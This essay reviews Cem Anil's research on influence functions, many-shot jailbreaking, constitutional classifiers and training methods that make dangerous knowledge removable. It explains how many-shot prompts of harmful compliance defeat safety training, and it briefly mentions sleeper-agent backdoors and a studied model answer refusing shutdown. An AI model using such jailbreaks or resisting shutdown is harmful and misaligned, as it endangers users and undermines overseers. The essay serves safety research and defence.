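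The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers avoided building the matrix by using an iterative procedure, which could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. They had to repeat the procedure for every output they studied, and the largest models they studied this way had about 300 million parameters.

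Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The eigenvalue correction makes the approximation more accurate by measuring the curvature again along each direction these matrices define. The team had to compute the approximation only once per model.

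They also needed the gradient of every training example they wanted to check. Doing this for the whole training set would have taken as much computation as training the model, and they would have had to repeat it for each output. So they compressed the calculations for many outputs and processed them together in a single pass through the data. In most experiments they searched at least 10 million passages, which was still only a fraction of the data.

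The title page lists Grosse, Juhan Bae and Anil as "Core Research Contributors (Equal Contributions)" and gives all three a Toronto affiliation. Anil therefore deserves equal credit for the study, but the page does not show who did what, so his own part cannot be identified. Some of the study's main ideas came from earlier work. Grosse had helped invent the basic approximation in 2015, George and colleagues had added the eigenvalue correction in 2018, and Bae had led a 2022 paper on what influence functions measure in neural networks.

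### What larger models draw on

The team compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages for the smallest model often just shared words with the output. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to be shut down and said it wanted to "continue existing". The top passages for the smallest model included a text on Israeli coalition politics that used the same phrase. For the largest model, they were a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, faces being left behind by its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. For a sum about selling hair clips, the influential passages included a legal document about clips in a lift for the smallest model and passages of mathematical reasoning for the largest.

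Influence across languages also grew with model size. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no effect on Korean and Turkish versions of the same exchange.

No single passage explained a typical answer. The highest influence scores roughly followed a power law, so a few passages mattered much more than most. But for the eight outputs the team plotted, no passage raised the answer's probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. The team took this as evidence that the models rarely copy individual passages. They also thought the model had produced the shutdown answer by imitating similar texts, not by planning, but they called the evidence weak.

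The most surprising result was that a training sentence's influence depended heavily on word order. The team invented the fact "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewordings helped as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and what remained did not change when the team deleted the words about the presidency. The sentence made the name more likely without teaching the model whose name it was. In translation examples, swapping the order of the English and Mandarin texts cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. Other researchers soon found the same failure in models' answers and named it the reversal curse.

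*Connecting the Dots* (2024), on which Anil was fifth of seven authors, showed that models can combine facts from separate documents. After fine-tuning only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, a model could identify the city as Paris. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but it means that deleting dangerous facts from training data may not keep a model from inferring them.

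### Can the estimates be trusted?

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a more local quantity, which is how the parameters would respond to an example if kept close to their trained values. They did not retrain the large models. EK-FAC matched the local quantity about as well as the older procedure did and was far faster. However, the comparison does not show that the method captures larger changes during training. The study also left out fine-tuning and the attention layers, which carry information between words.

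The strongest criticism came a year later, when Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

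*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a keyword search called BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Anil and his co-authors had earlier tried a version of BM25 to narrow the candidates, and they warned that it would hide the abstract connections they were looking for. Benchmarks that reward finding a passage with the right fact may therefore undervalue influence functions, but that does not answer the objection about behaviour.

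Retraining is a better test but takes a lot of computing time, about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends influence functions to circuits inside a model and checks the results by changing the training data. These direct tests provide evidence that the 2023 study lacked.

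EK-FAC is still in use. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it as a practical compromise between compute and accuracy, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests it alongside other methods. Software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) now makes attribution easier to run on large models. Grosse and Bae published three more papers together on the subject in 2024 and 2025, without Anil.

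## Many-shot jailbreaking and later safety work at Anthropic

Anil's best-known paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, written with Durmus and colleagues, combined his earlier interests in robustness to attack and in learning from examples in a prompt. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The paper studied one that consists of a long prompt with hundreds of examples ("shots") of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

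Prompts of that length had only recently become possible. At the start of 2023, models could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, when Anthropic announced the finding in *Many-shot jailbreaking*, some could take in a million or more.

Anil is the first and corresponding author. The clearest evidence of his role is *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, a page on co-author Rylan Schaeffer's website. Schaeffer calls himself "very much a middle author" and says he tested the open models and helped Anil answer the reviewers. This suggests that Anil ran the project through to publication, but it does not show which ideas or experiments were Anil's.

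### How the effect grows with the number of examples

The team tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. They measured how often Claude 2.0 answered harmful requests in four categories. With up to four examples, it answered less than 1% of requests in every category. With 205 examples, the rate ranged from 39% for violent or hateful content to 73% for deception. A separate part of the team, using its own code, ran the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best other attack reported for Claude 2.0.

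Success rates cannot show a trend while the model is still refusing everything. The team therefore also measured the probability that a model gives to a particular harmful reply, which can rise long before the model produces one. The average negative logarithm of this probability followed a simple law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

- P is the probability of the harmful reply after n examples, and E stands for the average over many requests. A lower total means that the reply is more likely.
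- C sets the height of the curve. With one example, the total is C + K.
- α, the exponent, sets how fast the total falls as examples are added.
- K is the level that the total approaches as n becomes very large.

If K is zero, this is a power law, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. C sets the line's height and α sets its steepness. Developers can use the law to estimate how many examples an attack would need before anyone attempts it. Anil says he wants this kind of forecast from scaling laws.

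### The link to ordinary learning

The team found the same pattern on six harmless sets of questions on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. The more worked examples the prompt contained, the more probable the right answer became, again following a power law. They concluded that the attack probably uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to remove the weakness without damaging an ability that users rely on.

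Two curves of the same shape can have different causes, so this is only suggestive evidence. The team offered a simplified account of why in-context learning might follow a power law. Suppose a model summarizes each example as a list of numbers and averages these lists before it answers. With n examples, the average typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. These errors go in all directions, so their direct effects cancel out. The remaining effect depends on the square of the error, which shrinks as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The team left it to others to test whether real models work this way.

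Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to have a higher α, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same level. The team found this worrying because larger models could also do the most harm. The simplified account does not explain this trend, since its exponent is the same for every model.

The pattern also did not hold on two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The team accurately fit those results with a formula in which α is the same at every model size and only the constant term depends on size. Larger models were better at those tasks from the start but did not learn faster from examples.

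### Why fine-tuning only delayed the attack

The team could also use the law to judge defences. A defence that raises C makes an attacker use more examples, whereas one that lowers α towards zero would make extra examples almost useless.

Invented figures for a harmless task, such as getting a model to answer in rhyme, illustrate the difference. Suppose K is 0, α is 0.5 and C is 4. After 16 examples, the total is 4/√16, or 1. If training doubles C to 8, the model needs 64 examples to reach 1, four times as many. The table compares this with a change that keeps C at 4 and cuts α to 0.1.

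| Examples | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.48 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.03 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

With α at 0.1, the model would need about a million examples to reach 1.

In the team's experiments, fine-tuning raised C and left α essentially unchanged. (One caption in the paper describes the intercept, which corresponds to C, as decreasing, but the main text and the equation imply that it increases.) The same pattern held for ordinary safety training, whether the model learned from sample answers or by reinforcement, and for training the model to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts. Anthropic said that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

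Anil and colleagues acknowledged that a long enough delay might be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but they doubted that it would work in the long term. They thought a lasting defence would have to lower α or raise K, but they saw no significant change in K either.

The evidence on targeted training is limited. The training prompts had at most ten examples and the test prompts at most 30, far fewer than the hundreds at which the attack was most effective. The reinforcement learning test also used a smaller version of Claude 2.0. The team said that a different kind of fine-tuning might still work.

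*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), on which Anil is 14th of 39 authors, showed that standard safety training could fail to remove harmful behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

### Warnings in the prompt, and the decision to publish

Changing the prompt before it reached the model was more effective. In one test, the team added examples of the model refusing harmful questions, which cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%. In another, they put written warnings before and after the user's text, which cut it to 2%.

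The paper's main text says these figures are for deception alone, while an appendix says the questions came from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because undefended success rates elsewhere in the paper, with the same number of examples, average 59% across the four categories, close to the 61% here, whereas the rate for deception was 73%.

The team did not test whether the warnings made the model less useful, for example by causing it to refuse harmless questions. So the 2% result is promising, but it does not show that the defence was ready to use. In April 2024 Anthropic said it had put some protections in place and was still studying the trade-offs.

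Before publishing, the team met with many other developers of language models to explain the attack and the defences it had tried. Anthropic argued that the attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon, and that it was better to fix such problems before models became capable of catastrophic harm. The team accepted that malicious users could easily adopt the method, but judged that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweighed this risk, referring to the models of early 2024. It also wrote that a complete fix might not exist.

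### A fine-tuning method that did change the slope

A year later, a co-author of the original paper found a more effective form of fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 4,000 conversations, some of them many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal and the others ordinary. They also tested input sanitization, which strips special formatting markers from the user's text before the model reads it.

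After fine-tuning, adding more examples increased the likelihood of a harmful reply much less, and on three of the four test sets it had no such effect. In the insults test, the original model responded appropriately only 3% or 4% of the time after 48 examples, depending on which of two language models judged the replies. The fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time.

They think their method worked better than the 2024 training because their training data included attacks altered to get around input sanitization. A model trained without these examples did not generalize beyond the attacks it had seen.

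The fine-tuned model also learned a harmless parity task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This weakens the argument that a defence must damage in-context learning. But in long, friendly conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

Extra examples still strengthened the attack somewhat on the fourth test set. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the defence would begin to fail there at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They regarded this as out of reach because they gave the model's limit as 8,192 tokens. But Meta released Llama 3.1 with a limit of 128,000 tokens, so Ackerman and Panickssery could have tested for the failure. Their results show that fine-tuning can reduce how much extra examples strengthen the attack, at least in a small model, but not that it solves the problem for long prompts.

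### Classifiers around the model

Later in 2024, Anil was a joint first author of *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, which introduced tests of whether a model could secretly undermine the people who oversee and use it.

Anthropic's next major defence against jailbreaks relied on separate models to catch harmful content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used one classifier to check what the user sends to the chatbot and another to check the reply as it appears. They wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content is allowed, and had a language model generate training examples from it. If a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and retrain the classifiers. A classifier that checks replies can block harmful text whatever prompt produced it, so it is well suited to stopping many-shot attacks, although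 the chatbot itself remains just as susceptible to them.

People hired to attack an early version spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

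Anil's part in this project is unclear. dblp's *Cem Anil* page lists him tenth of 43 authors, but most of the names around his are in nearly alphabetical order, so his position is little evidence of his role.

Anil is not an author of the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). Its system runs a check that needs little computation on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. The system uses a fortieth of the computation needed by the design the developers started from, a single classifier that reads the whole conversation.

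### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

Classifiers leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a successful attack can still reach it. Anil's other two papers since the start of 2025, as listed by dblp, are about training models so that developers can remove such knowledge.

The usual approach is to filter the training data, but this requires accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of everything it flagged was harmless. Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and treats the training examples in three ways:

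- Examples labelled dangerous can change only the reserved part.
- For some of the examples labelled safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Examples with no clear label can change the whole network.

After training, developers set the reserved part to zero. The method can work even when some dangerous examples are unlabeled, because those examples still mostly change the reserved part, which has already begun to specialize in the subject.

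The team tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than one trained on filtered data, though the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. When the team retrained the model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens to recover fully, compared with 13 million for a model that had been put through an unlearning method after training. The new method copes better with poor labels than filtering does, but it resists retraining no better than strict filtering, which also took 92 million tokens to undo.

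Anil is the last author and shares equal advising credit with Erik Jones. The lead author, Igor Shilov, was in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anil's role was thus closer to a supervisor's than on his earlier papers.

Some users need dangerous knowledge for good reasons. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need a model that understands virology. To serve such users, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a small module for each sensitive subject, which the developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. Training text on virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared network. Anil is tenth of eleven authors, eight of whom work at the company AE Studio. The paper lists his affiliation as Anthropic, so he was still connected with the company in July 2026.

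The team measured a model's knowledge by how much of an ordinary model's training would have produced the same performance. In a test with children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on topics that were switched on, matching an ordinary model after 95% of its training. Separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. For one topic that was switched off, the scores were 0.61 and 0.65 respectively. These are far from zero, presumably because stories on different topics use much of the same language.

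The team also trained models with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the restricted subjects. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had a greater effect in larger models, while performance on other subjects stayed close to normal. One training run produced five combinations of abilities, which would have required five runs with filtering.

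The modular model resisted retraining about as well as filtered models did, but the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on each subject. The team expects that an attacker with much more data would recover some of the knowledge, as with filtered models. Removing knowledge from a model also cannot stop a user from supplying it in the prompt. Anil and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model unable to give dangerous biochemical instructions might be able to give them with several textbooks in its context.
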